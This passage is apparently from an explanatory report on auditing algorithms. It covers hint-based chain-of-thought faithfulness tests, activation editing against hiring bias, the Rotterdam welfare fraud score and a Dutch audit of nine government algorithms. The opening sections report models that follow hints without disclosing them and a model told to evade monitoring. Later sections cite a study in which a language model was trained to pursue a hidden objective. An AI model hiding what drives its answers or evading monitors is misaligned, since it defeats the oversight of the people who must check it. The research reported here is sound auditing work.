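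To check the method, the researchers instructed a model to apply certain biases secretly, and the search found 85% of them. The search can still miss details that the first model doesn't propose, and rewriting an application may change more than the intended detail. A quality check removed 42% of the proposed details for reasons like this.

### Do reasoning models disclose what influenced them?

Many newer models produce a long chain of thought, or CoT, before they answer. To test whether the CoT is faithful, researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours answer A. If the model switches to A, they check whether its CoT mentions relying on the hint.

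In early tests, the rate at which models disclosed using a hint was as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Anthropic then reported that its newer models hardly used the hints, which would make the test uninformative. But *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 study that used an automated research system from Redwood Research, found that all 30 models it tested still followed hints. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely disclosed doing so.

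The exact disclosure rates are too unreliable to rank models. The 2026 study could not reproduce the original figures for DeepSeek-R1, and two judge models gave quite different rates for the same reasoning. Many of the newest commercial models also show users only a summary of their reasoning, so a hint missing from the summary may be present in the full reasoning.

*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) compared simple hints with ones that required a calculation. All 11 models tested followed simple hints, often without disclosing it. Most rarely followed the complex ones without disclosing it, probably because they needed to write out the calculation. This is reassuring for tasks that require long planning but less so for hiring, because a model needs no calculation to respond to a name on a résumé.

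How a model receives information can also affect whether it discloses using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a person's preferences, such as their politics, and checked whether the models disclosed tailoring their answers to those preferences. Every model disclosed this less often when it had to infer the preference from material such as emails, and less often when the information came from a software tool instead of the user's message. Hiring software often meets both conditions, since it may fetch résumés from a database and the model would have to infer an applicant's race. The study did not test hiring, so its results are only a reason to expect the same problem there.

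Newer models may be harder to check. OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* explains that the findings come largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring. It also concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the reasoning.

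### Looking inside the model

One such method is to examine a model's activations, the lists of numbers it calculates as it processes a text. This requires the model's weights. Karvonen and Marks used it to look for race and sex in four open-weight models:

1. They ran each model on texts that differed in the person's race or sex, and averaged the activations for each group.
2. They subtracted one group's average from the other's, which gave a direction that separates the two groups.
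3. While the model judged résumés, they moved every activation to the midpoint between the groups along that direction, and left the rest unchanged.

If *v* is an activation, *u* is the direction (scaled to length 1) and *b* is the midpoint, the edited activation is

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *u* − *b*)*u*.

Suppose the average position along the direction is 3 for White-associated names and 1 for Black-associated names. The edit moves every résumé to 2, so the model can no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. In the hiring tests, the edit usually cut the bias to under 1 percentage point and always to under 2.5.

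The edit also helps explain why a model prefers some applicants. In one test, the researchers removed the names and added membership of a university alumni network. Some models preferred members from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, to those from Georgetown and Emory. The paired test alone could not show whether the models were responding to race or to something else about the universities, such as prestige. But an edit based on explicit information about race in a separate set of texts greatly reduced the preference, which suggests that the models had inferred race from the university.

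An auditor who finds race in the activations still has to change that feature and see whether the decision changes, as with the shortcuts in skin images. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) changed a direction that represents expertise and found that it influenced hiring decisions. The direction's strength differed by race and sex, even where the decisions did not directly show a difference. Such a result might warn an auditor that a bias could appear with another prompt. Karvonen and Marks looked for early signs of this kind and found some evidence that models with more internal features related to race or sex later showed more bias. They had too few models to be confident, and they could not reliably predict which warnings against discrimination would fail.

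Activations may also show when a model reaches its decision. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites a study in which models settled on an answer early and then kept writing reasoning that did not affect it. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool that a recruiter could use to compare a model's internal representations of two matched résumés, but nobody has yet shown that it works.

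Editing can have side effects. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 percentage points. With realistic prompts, it also raised the share of candidates that Gemma 3 12B accepted from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the removal of bias, but that can explain only part of this 13.5-point increase, so the edit must also have changed something else about how the model judged résumés. Even if the acceptance rates of two groups of equal size had differed by 12 points, raising the lower rate to match the higher one would have increased the overall rate by only 6 points.

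The four models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose weights outsiders cannot inspect. The commercial providers could run the same tests, or let an auditor run them under the kinds of secure access described earlier. The auditor would have to calculate new directions for each model, so this evidence would also stop applying when a provider replaced the model.

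## Rotterdam's welfare fraud score examined from the inside

Outsiders almost never get a deployed model's file together with its code and training data. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports got all three for a model that Rotterdam used to choose welfare recipients for investigation. This let them study where the model's data came from, how well it worked and why it gave the scores it did.

### How the score worked

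Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people. In 2017 it began to rank them by risk, using a model that the consulting firm Accenture had helped to build. Lighthouse Reports' *Methodology* describes the version the city used in 2020 and 2021, a gradient boosting machine with 315 inputs and 500 decision trees. Training builds the trees one after another, fitting each to reduce the errors of those before it. Each tree applies up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person's data and outputs a number. The program combines the 500 numbers and scales the result to a score between 0 and 1.

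Anyone in the top tenth of the list, or 3,000 of 30,000 people, was likely to face an investigation. But the city typically called in 1,000 to 1,500 people a year and might not pick the same person two years in a row. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had home visits, and small errors could lead the city to cut their benefits or demand money back.

The inputs included age, sex, district and the length of a person's last relationship. According to WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), 54 of them were caseworkers' subjective judgements. The system stored any written comment as 1 and an empty field as 0, so a note that someone showed no desire to achieve results had the same effect as a note that they did. The caseworkers' manual did not mention that their notes would feed a risk score. Half the people had the code 0 for native language, and the city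 did not know what that code meant.

### How the journalists got the files

According to the Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), the journalists sent more than 100 records requests across eight European countries, and Rotterdam was the only city to share its code. The city also released the list of inputs and its own evaluations, but for about a year it refused to release the model file, which was needed to calculate scores. It argued that fraudsters would use the file to game the system. The journalists answered that people can hardly change their age, the most influential input. This answer is good for age but weaker for inputs that recipients could misreport, such as the number of roommates.

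During the negotiations, the city agreed at one point to create synthetic training data (artificial records with similar patterns) and at another to let the journalists test the real records on an isolated computer in its basement. It backed out both times. In September 2022 an independent committee heard the journalists' appeal, and its chair asked whether the city could send her the model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file.

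The city still refused to share the training records, citing privacy, and sent charts of each input's distribution instead. The code behind the charts turned out to contain the records, which covered 12,707 people but did not include names, phone numbers or postcodes.

Such access is rare. In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers describes a US advocacy group that still did not know all the inputs to one company's benefit fraud software after tracking it for several years.

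### Whether to use the leaked records

Lighthouse Reports moved the records to secure storage, restricted access and consulted privacy experts and media lawyers. It decided to use the records and delete them after publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law and on the public interest in a system that had selected thousands of people for investigation. The city reported the leak to its privacy officer and asked the journalists to delete the data.

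The welfare recipients had no say in the use of their records. Removing names gives limited protection when each record holds 315 details, some of them about a person's mental health or relationships. The journalists later wrote that the records were not essential to their experiment, though using them made it more robust.

On the other hand, the city had withdrawn both of its safer offers, and tests on badly made artificial records would have been easy to dismiss. The journalists also limited the exposure of personal data by releasing synthetic records for others to repeat the tests, and by slightly altering the scores in a published chart of 1,000 real people. Their decision to use real records seems defensible, but testing inside the city's own building would have protected recipients better. Amsterdam later agreed to a similar arrangement.

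### Labels from past investigations

The training records came from people the city had already investigated, and each label recorded whether the city had found a violation. Deliberate fraud and honest mistakes got the same label. The law requires recipients to report changes in their finances or living situation, and the city attributes many violations to people not understanding the reporting process.

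About half of the training cases had the "fraud" label. The city found violations in only about 21% of its random investigations, which means many of the training cases must have been selected in other ways. For example, if a quarter of them had been selected at random, about 60% of the rest would have needed to contain violations.

WIRED reports that some investigations began with anonymous tips or themed checks, such as a check of all the men in one postcode. A model trained on the results can learn a pattern that does not exist. Suppose 21% of both men and women have broken a rule. The city checks 1,000 men at random and finds 210 violations. It checks 1,000 women after tips from neighbours, which are right half the time, and finds 500. A model trained on these records will wrongly learn that women are more than twice as likely to break the rules.

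Rotterdam retrained its model every year, which could also make the problem worse. The city told Lighthouse Reports that the training data included cases chosen by the risk model. If one year's model sent more young mothers for investigation, the next year's data would contain more violations by young mothers. The city declined to explain how it had chosen the people in the data, so outsiders could not measure either effect.

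### Somewhat better than chance

The city's own evaluation found the model was 50% better at predicting fraud than random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed its ROC curve for the journalists, called it "essentially random guessing". Both descriptions can fit the same model.

Suppose 21% of the 30,000 recipients, or 6,300 people, have broken a rule. If the city investigated 3,000 people at random, it would find 630 of them. A model that did 50% better would find 945, and the other 2,055 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. This model would catch 15% of the people who broke a rule and flag about 9% of those who did not, so it would be only slightly above the diagonal line that represents guessing.

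Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), a privacy assessment for a planned successor, defends the model's usefulness. From 2018 to 2021, investigations based on the model led the city to end or reclaim benefits more often than random or themed checks did. The comparison is more credible because the investigators did not know how the city had selected each person, but an average improvement does not show whom the model's mistakes affected.

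The city could have begun to answer that question with a script in its own code, which tested whether people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status were over-represented in the top tenth. The data scientists' handbook did not mention the script, and the city confirmed that nobody had used it. Annemarie de Rotte, the city's director of income, told WIRED that staff had run similar tests and found that some groups were over-represented. The city removed some inputs but kept using the model for a time. In 2021 Richard Moti, a member of the city's executive, still insisted that there was "no bias in both the input and output".

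### Changing one trait in every record

The journalists compared groups in two ways:

1. They scored all the training records and set a threshold that flagged the top 10%.
2. For a simple comparison, they calculated what share of each group, such as men and women, scored above the threshold.
3. For a controlled comparison, they made two copies of every record. They set the sex to male in one copy and female in the other, and left everything else alone.
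4. They scored both copies and compared the results.

This is the paired test from the hiring experiments, applied to rows of data instead of résumés. If *G* is the trait and *C* stands for all the other inputs, the controlled comparison checks whether

P(flagged | *G* = 1, *C* = *c*) = P(flagged | *G* = 0, *C* = *c*).

Some inputs have to change together. For example, a record that lists someone as a parent must also list at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such rules in the code and data and built them into the tests. They repeated the tests on synthetic records, in case the model's scores for people in its training data were unusual.

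| Trait | Simple comparison of real records | Controlled comparison, changing only the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | Almost twice as likely to be flagged as people who have | More than 1.5 times as likely |
| Parent | Slightly more than twice as likely to be flagged as non-parents | With one child, flagged 1.09 times as often as the 10% average |
| Woman | Average score 0.01 higher than men's | Average score almost 0.02 higher |

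About 20 inputs measured language skills. When the journalists changed the inputs for Dutch proficiency, records showing poor Dutch were 2.22 times as likely to be flagged as copies showing good Dutch. Women were about 1.25 times as likely to be flagged as men. Age had a larger effect than sex or parenthood. Changing only age moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with younger people scoring higher.

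### Why the two comparisons differ

In the simple comparison, groups differ in many ways at once. Being a woman raised the average score by almost 0.02, but women also had other traits that lowered it, so the gap between real women and men was only 0.01. Lighthouse Reports suggests that one of these traits may have been better Dutch. In the synthetic records, the other traits outweighed the effect of sex, so men were slightly more likely to be flagged.

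Parents, by contrast, more often had other traits that raised the score, such as a past relationship. Parenthood itself had little effect, so deleting the inputs about children would have done little to lower parents' scores. Finding out who ends up on the list requires the simple comparison, because the controlled one shows only how the model uses an input.

The controlled comparison cannot detect discrimination based on a trait that is missing from the inputs. The model had no ethnicity field to change, but it did have language inputs, which can act as a proxy for ethnicity. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights had already concluded that selecting people as high risk because of their language is indirect discrimination by origin. The city refused to tell the journalists how many of its welfare recipients had a migration background, so they could not measure the ethnic gap directly.

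### Profiles that combine several traits

The journalists interviewed people who had been investigated and used their circumstances to build profiles. WIRED started with a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. He ranked 16,815th on a list of 30,000, where anyone ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation.

| Change to the record | Places moved towards investigation |
|---|---|
| Female instead of male | 4,542 |
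| Two children | 2,134 |
| Single after a long relationship | 3,267 |
| Trouble paying bills | 1,959 |

The resulting person, whom WIRED calls Sara, ranks 28,717th. The ranks are approximate because Lighthouse Reports had to simulate the list from the average and spread of scores that the city provided. The effect of each change also depends on the order in which the changes are made, which Shapley values address by averaging over every order. The trees can use data about children to score a woman where they would use data about finances to score a man, so the same change can affect two people quite differently.

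When the journalists gave every record the traits of a migrant mother, more than 26% scored above the threshold. That was more than five times the share that did so when they gave every record the traits of a single Dutch man.

### The strongest input and 52 young people

The findings about age show why it helps to examine the data, the performance and the reasons for outputs together. People under 27 made up 6.93% of Rotterdam's welfare recipients but only 52 of the 12,707 records in the training data, where a representative set would have included about 880.

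The model gave its highest scores to young people, the age group it had the least evidence about. An auditor needed both the training data and the model to find this. The data alone would have revealed the shortage of young people, but that would have mattered little if the model had ignored age. Running the model would have shown only that young people scored higher, which might reflect a real difference in how often they broke the rules. The city's overall evaluation could not settle whether it did, because young people were too small a group to affect the result much.

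If 26 of the 52 young people had broken a rule, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 37% to 63%. If 440 of 880 had, it would run from about 47% to 53%. Both intervals assume a random sample. If many of the 52 came from a themed check, such as one on young men in one neighbourhood, adding more records from such checks would narrow the interval without correcting the sampling bias.

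Scores fell steadily with age, and the training data included thousands of older people, so the age effect is not entirely meaningless. But WIRED calls the sample of young people "so small it was effectively useless", and the model had to score a 22-year-old mostly from a pattern among older people. The scores of people under 27 are therefore much harder to defend than the difference in scores between a 40-year-old and a 60-year-old.

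A review of the input list would have missed this. The non-profit Algorithm Audit asked an independent committee which of Rotterdam's inputs a city could acceptably use. In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) rejected sex, low literacy and number of children, among other inputs, but accepted age. They left data quality out of their advice because they thought existing guidance covered it.

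### What the journalists could not find out

The leaked records did not include the labels, and the city refused to provide them. The journalists could therefore show that the model flagged some groups more often, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. In Amsterdam, they had error totals for each group but no individual records.

The missing labels matter because a higher flagging rate is not necessarily a mistake. People with poor Dutch may make more errors on official forms, and a model trained to predict any violation could correctly score them higher. Treating that score as a sign of dishonesty would still be wrong. El Aazani and colleagues accept that low literacy can indicate a risk of mistakes. They would give a city more room to use low literacy to offer help, but not to select people for a stressful check.

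Even the labels would have only partly solved the problem, because officials had found violations where they had chosen to look. A fair comparison of error rates would need the results of the random checks alone, and the journalists did not know which records came from those checks.

As with altered loan applications, some of the changed records may describe people who are unlikely to exist, such as a 62-year-old with a small child. The 130 rules exclude only impossible combinations. The synthetic records mostly gave similar results, but this is only mildly reassuring because the journalists generated them from the same data.

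The percentages would also differ for the city's real recipients, who tended to have lower scores than the people in the training data. Using an estimate of the real threshold would have flagged nearly half of the migrant mother records instead of 26%. The experiment covered only the last version of the model, which shared about 70% of its inputs with the version from 2017 and 2018.

### An earlier warning and the city's response

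The Rekenkamer Rotterdam, the city's Court of Audit, had raised some of these problems two years before the journalists published. Its April 2021 report, *gekleurde technologie*, warned that low literacy could act as a proxy and lead to biased results. The report found no record of how the city had settled ethical questions about the model, and concluded that recipients could not find out what part the model had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the report's recommendations.

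The city also defended itself in a reply that a government minister relayed to the Dutch parliament that June. According to *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (Bouchallikh, Bromet and Knops, 2021), the city said that the model estimated a risk and did not detect fraud. It added that an internal audit had found that careful thought had gone into preventing bias, and that the inputs contained no protected characteristics such as nationality. The inputs did exclude nationality, but they included sex and marital status, which Dutch equal treatment law also protects.

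The city stopped using the model in 2021 and went back to selecting people at random while it worked on a successor. It planned to train the new model only on cases from random checks, which would remove the bias introduced by tips and themed checks. It also wanted the people selected to match the welfare population, so that if 40% of recipients were women, 40% of those selected would be too. This would equalise flagging rates but not necessarily error rates, a conflict that also arose in Amsterdam.

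The performance target was much less ambitious, at 1% better than random selection. The city wrongly claimed in its privacy assessment that a model trained on random checks must "by definition" be more effective than random selection. A model can learn patterns from old cases that do not hold for new ones.

The city never put the successor into use. It told the council in a September letter, *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (Gemeente Rotterdam, 2023), that it had paused development. It also maintained that the investigations had been periodic reviews, not fraud investigations, and that it had never used an algorithm for the latter. El Aazani and colleagues accept the formal distinction but point out that recipients can still experience such a review as an accusation.

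The Court of Audit later examined the city's other algorithms. It identified more than 60 that might carry risks and found that some were still missing from the city's public register, according to Gemeente.nu's *Gemeenten worstelen met ethische risico's AI deel 2*.

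## Nine Dutch government algorithms under one audit framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the national counterpart of Rotterdam's Court of Audit, examines central government and the independent bodies that carry out public tasks. In May 2022 it reported on nine algorithms used by government and concluded that six did not meet basic requirements. Its auditors asked every organisation the same questions about governance, data, privacy and computer security, then had to combine very different kinds of findings into one verdict on each algorithm.

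### The Court's access and its questions

The Dutch Government Accounts Act gives the Court a legal right to inspect ministries' records and obtain information from independent bodies with statutory tasks, such as the police. Many of the auditors described so far depended instead on a company's consent, a records request or a leak. According to the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Court's auditors saw the models and could usually understand in outline how they worked.

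The Netherlands Court of Audit had published the framework a year earlier, in *Understanding algorithms* (2021). The government had no common requirements for algorithms, so the Court based the framework's 63 questions on existing laws and standards and consulted many government organisations.

| Part | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 8 | Is the algorithm's purpose on record? What has the agency agreed with outside suppliers? |
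| Model and data | 24 | Are the data representative? Do the inputs already contain the answer? Does the model create bias? |
| Privacy | 15 | Has the agency assessed the risks to personal data? Does it collect more than it needs? |
| IT controls | 16 | Who can change the code? Does a log record the changes? |

Ethics, the fifth part of the framework, has no questions of its own. The Court linked the questions in the other four parts to ethical principles such as fairness and human autonomy.

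### How the auditors graded the evidence

1. Each agency explained how it had limited each risk and supplied documents to prove it.
2. At least two auditors graded every control as effective, partly effective or not effective, using the documents, interviews and what they observed during the interviews. The whole team then checked the grades for consistency.
3. The agency could respond and send more evidence, after which the auditors graded the controls again.
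4. The auditors rated the remaining risk as low, medium or high. An ineffective control meant a high risk unless the context or another measure reduced it.
5. An algorithm failed if the remaining risk was high on even one important element. The published summary shows 12 of these.

The agencies' responses changed the findings. The Court wrote in its draft that the National Office for Identity Data had no public privacy policy, but removed the claim when the office produced one.

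The auditors graded controls and did not measure error rates. An algorithm therefore failed if the agency using it could not show that a risk was under control, whether or not the algorithm had harmed anyone, and a pass is not evidence that an algorithm is accurate.

### Three passes and six fails

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Can it approve a case alone? | Result and main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
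| Driver testing office | Assesses medical fitness to drive | Yes | Passed |
| Judicial collection agency | Finds names and addresses for traffic fines | No | Passed |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Alerts councils to welfare payments to check | No | Passed |
| Enterprise Agency | Scores applications for Covid business support | Yes | Failed: IT controls |
| Benefits department | Assesses applications for housing benefit | Yes | Failed: IT controls |
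| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Yes | Failed: IT controls |
| National Office for Identity Data | Checks the quality of passport photos | No | Failed: outsourcing, bias, privacy, IT controls |
| Migration directorate | Searches for earlier registrations of foreign nationals | No | Failed: outsourcing, IT controls |
| Police | Predicts where and when crime is likely | No | Failed: bias, privacy, IT controls |

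All six agencies that failed were unable to show that only authorized staff could access the data or change the algorithm. Most of the nine agencies did not check for bias and did not routinely have the expertise to do so. The three algorithms that passed were technically simple. The Court deliberately chose algorithms that seemed risky, so six failures in nine cannot be used to estimate the failure rate across government.

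The passport photo software failed in every part of the framework. An outside supplier had built it and ran it under a contract without clear agreements about the algorithm, so the office could not check that it still worked properly. The office did not know which features of a photo the software used. The Court therefore could not rule out that the software rejected photos of people of some nationalities more often. The office had not assessed the effects on personal data, and it could not tell whether the supplier was controlling security risks.

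The Court could not use its legal powers to obtain this information because the office did not have it. The office could have filled one gap with a query test, by photographing volunteers from different groups under the same conditions and comparing how often the software rejected them.

The traffic fine algorithm uses a number plate to look up a name and address in the vehicle authority's records. The collection agency had a written agreement with that authority about the quality of its service, and regularly monitored performance and disruptions. The agency had also assessed the privacy risks and controlled who could change the system. The algorithm used no information about nationality, and a simple look-up has little room for the biases that a model can learn from past decisions. The Court passed the algorithm but published no error rate for it, so the pass does not show how often fines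 go to the previous owner after a car is sold.

The police system shows how the parts of the framework overlap. It learned from historical crime data, which may reflect where officers patrolled most. The police did not check its predictions for bias or carry out a privacy assessment. They also collected nationality data that the system did not use in its calculations.

At the Enterprise Agency, the algorithm approved low-risk applications, and businesses received the money within five days. Only an official could reject an application. The agency used its experience to improve later versions but did not analyse the differences between what businesses applied for and what they received. It therefore could not show whether its decisions were right.

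### What the government did next

The state secretary for digitalisation asked ministries' information and privacy officers whether the agencies could responsibly keep using the six algorithms while fixing them. Their answers satisfied her that the agencies could. The agencies had begun to work on the risks, but this assurance came from inside the government, and the Court had not yet tested any fixes.

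Several agencies disputed some of the conclusions. In *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit called the responses of the police and the migration service particularly worrying and wanted the responsible minister to make both address the risks. The government later told parliament, in a document published by Officiële bekendmakingen, that it was preparing its own framework, based partly on the Court's.

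The Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) warned that when an algorithm is switched off, officials have more manual work and get fewer warnings of misuse. In 2020, the Benefits department had stopped using an older risk model, which the data protection authority found discriminatory because it used nationality. Without the model, the department needed more people to check applications.

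In 2024 the Court surveyed AI across central government and counted 433 systems at 70 organisations. About half of the systems had not had a proper risk assessment, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. Only 5% were in the public Algorithm Register, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). About two-thirds of the 433 systems mainly supported internal work, such as turning speech into text, so an unregistered system is not necessarily used to make decisions about citizens.

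Other inspectors have since measured the performance of the risk tools that the Dutch probation service uses in about 44,000 cases a year (DutchNews.nl, 2026). Judges rely on the resulting reports when they set sentences or consider early release. The inspectors found that the system was wrong 20% of the time, or in about 8,800 cases a year if that rate holds across all cases. They probably could not have found this error rate from documents and interviews alone.

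### Why one strength cannot cancel another failure

Suppose an auditor scores each of the 12 elements as 1 for low risk, 2 for medium and 3 for high. An agency with 11 low scores and one high score has an average of 1.17, which looks excellent. Under the Court's rule only the worst score counts:

overall risk = max(*r*₁, *r*₂, …, *r*₁₂) = 3.

The stricter rule makes sense because the parts depend on one another. Suppose the invented bank from the first section has equal false positive rates for men and women, but dozens of employees can change its threshold without leaving a record. The error rates describe the system only on the day of the test, because nobody can show that the same threshold was in use a week later. Likewise, excellent security would not help a reliable borrower whom the model wrongly refuses.

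Another measure can compensate for a weak control if it addresses the same risk. If the bank cannot restrict who changes the threshold, it could have a separate team review all changes each day. More accurate predictions would not compensate, because they would not reduce the risk of improper changes.

An agency with a 95% chance of having each element in order, independently of the others, would pass all 12 only 54% of the time (0.95¹²). With a rule this strict, more systems fail under longer frameworks, so pass rates from frameworks of different lengths are not comparable. A single verdict also hides how serious the faults are. The Court's summary chart uses one colour for medium and high risks, so only the text shows that three agencies failed mainly on IT controls and three others failed on much more.

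Each claim also needs its own kind of evidence. Leaving nationality out of a model is evidence about its inputs but, as Amsterdam discovered, doesn't show whether the model makes equal errors across groups. Similarly, knowing that the procedure allows only officials to reject applications doesn't establish whether those officials catch mistakes.

Auditors of advanced AI face the same problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its argument about misalignment, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that developers did not intend, into eight claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI risks, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, but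 mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the company's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from the internal version of the company's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much wider access. Its reviewers also agreed that the risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not yet make structured claims about risk that outsiders can cleanly verify.

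### Frameworks that add testing

Xiaoxuan Liu and colleagues published the medical algorithmic audit in 2022. Auditors using it define a system's intended use and list the ways it could fail, with the likelihood and harm of each. They collect documents about the data and design, then test for those failures. They look for patterns in individual errors, compare groups of patients, and alter inputs to see what makes the system fail. Afterwards, the developer and the hospital decide whether to repair the system, restrict its use or stop using it.

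Lauren Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied this approach to a system that detects hip fractures in X-rays. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists, and 0.980 on X-rays from elsewhere. They found that the balance between missed fractures and false alarms had shifted substantially on the X-rays from elsewhere, and that the system made more errors on abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease. The area under the curve does not depend on the threshold, so someone who looked only at those figures could not have seen the shift and might have approved the system.

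The US Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework covers governance, data, performance and monitoring. It is organised more like the Dutch one but emphasises measured results more. Neither framework requires auditors to test the reasons for individual outputs as thoroughly as DeGrave's team did with the skin-cancer classifiers.

Evidence that broader audits find more faults comes mostly from single cases like the hip fracture study. In a rare comparison in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could inspect the model and its training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. This is weak evidence because there were only four teams, their skills differed, and the experiment compared levels of access rather than audit frameworks. A better test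 would plant several known faults in one system and randomly assign many teams to different frameworks.

### What the EU AI Act will require

The EU's AI Act legally requires much of this for high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. These requirements are separate from a refused applicant's right to an explanation and from the training-data summaries that makers of general-purpose models publish.

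| Subject | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Data | Providers must record where data came from, check them for bias, and use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible |
| Accuracy | Providers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and security, and state the accuracy in the instructions |
| Records | Providers must keep technical documents and build in automatic logs; organisations that use the system must normally keep the logs for at least six months |
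| Human oversight | Providers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it; users must assign trained staff |
| Monitoring | Providers must track performance after release and report serious incidents; users must monitor the system and tell the provider about risks |

For most of these uses, the provider checks its own system before selling it. Independent bodies check some biometric systems, as well as products such as medical devices that already need outside approval. National authorities can demand documents and data afterwards, and source code in limited circumstances. The Dutch ministries' own officers considered six algorithms safe enough to keep using after they had failed the Court's audit, so self-assessment may well miss or excuse similar faults.

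The postponement described earlier covers these duties. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, which also include education and critical infrastructure, according to National Law Review. For high-risk AI built into regulated products, they start in 2028, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. In the amending regulation, the European Parliament and Council blamed the postponement on late technical standards and delays in setting up national oversight.

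The same regulation eases the lack of data on ethnicity that limited several of the audits described earlier. Until now, the Act allowed only providers of high-risk systems to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI, but only in exceptional cases where strictly necessary and with strict safeguards.

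The Act is also narrower than the Court's framework because it does not cover programs that only carry out rules written by people. Some of the decision trees among the nine may therefore fall outside it. Dutch auditors found serious faults in such simple systems, which can affect as many people as complex ones.

### Objections to audits of this kind

An agency could satisfy the Court's framework while using an accurate, secure and well-documented algorithm for a purpose it should not pursue. Auditors check whether the purpose is recorded and whether the use of data is proportionate, but not whether the policy is right. The hospital score that predicted cost would have passed a test of how well it predicted cost. Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to screening every applicant, and its objection did not depend on the error rates.

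The usual reply is that parliament should choose policies and auditors should check how agencies carry them out. An audit can still force an agency to write down its algorithm's purpose, so that others can challenge that purpose. That works only if the people affected have a say. In its 2021 study, the Netherlands Court of Audit found that the government's use of algorithms centred on its own interests rather than those of citizens.

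Auditors also rarely test how the parts of a system work together. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI auditing and found 58 that made these interactions a central concern. Nearly two-thirds of those 58 proposed or discussed a method without applying an existing one. The researchers cite two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people, in which faults in how software, aircraft and pilot training fitted together were a contributing cause. Aviation regulators require tests of the whole system as well as its components.

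The Court's approach is a partial answer, since its auditors examined contracts, staff access and data from other agencies along with the model. But they followed an application in detail from the risk score to the official's decision for only one of the nine algorithms, the one used in the Covid support scheme. Describing that process also doesn't show where errors get through, as running cases through it could.

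Published audits also come mostly from rich countries. The review by Davis and colleagues includes work from India and China, but it covers only documents in English and would have missed local reports in other languages. Nearly every country has a public audit office, often with legal powers of access, and the Dutch framework is free to use. The Court described how it developed the framework in *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, an article in the journal of the international organisation of audit offices. An auditor in Kenya could ask a ministry there the same questions, but would still need Kenyan records to find out how often the ministry's algorithm was wrong.
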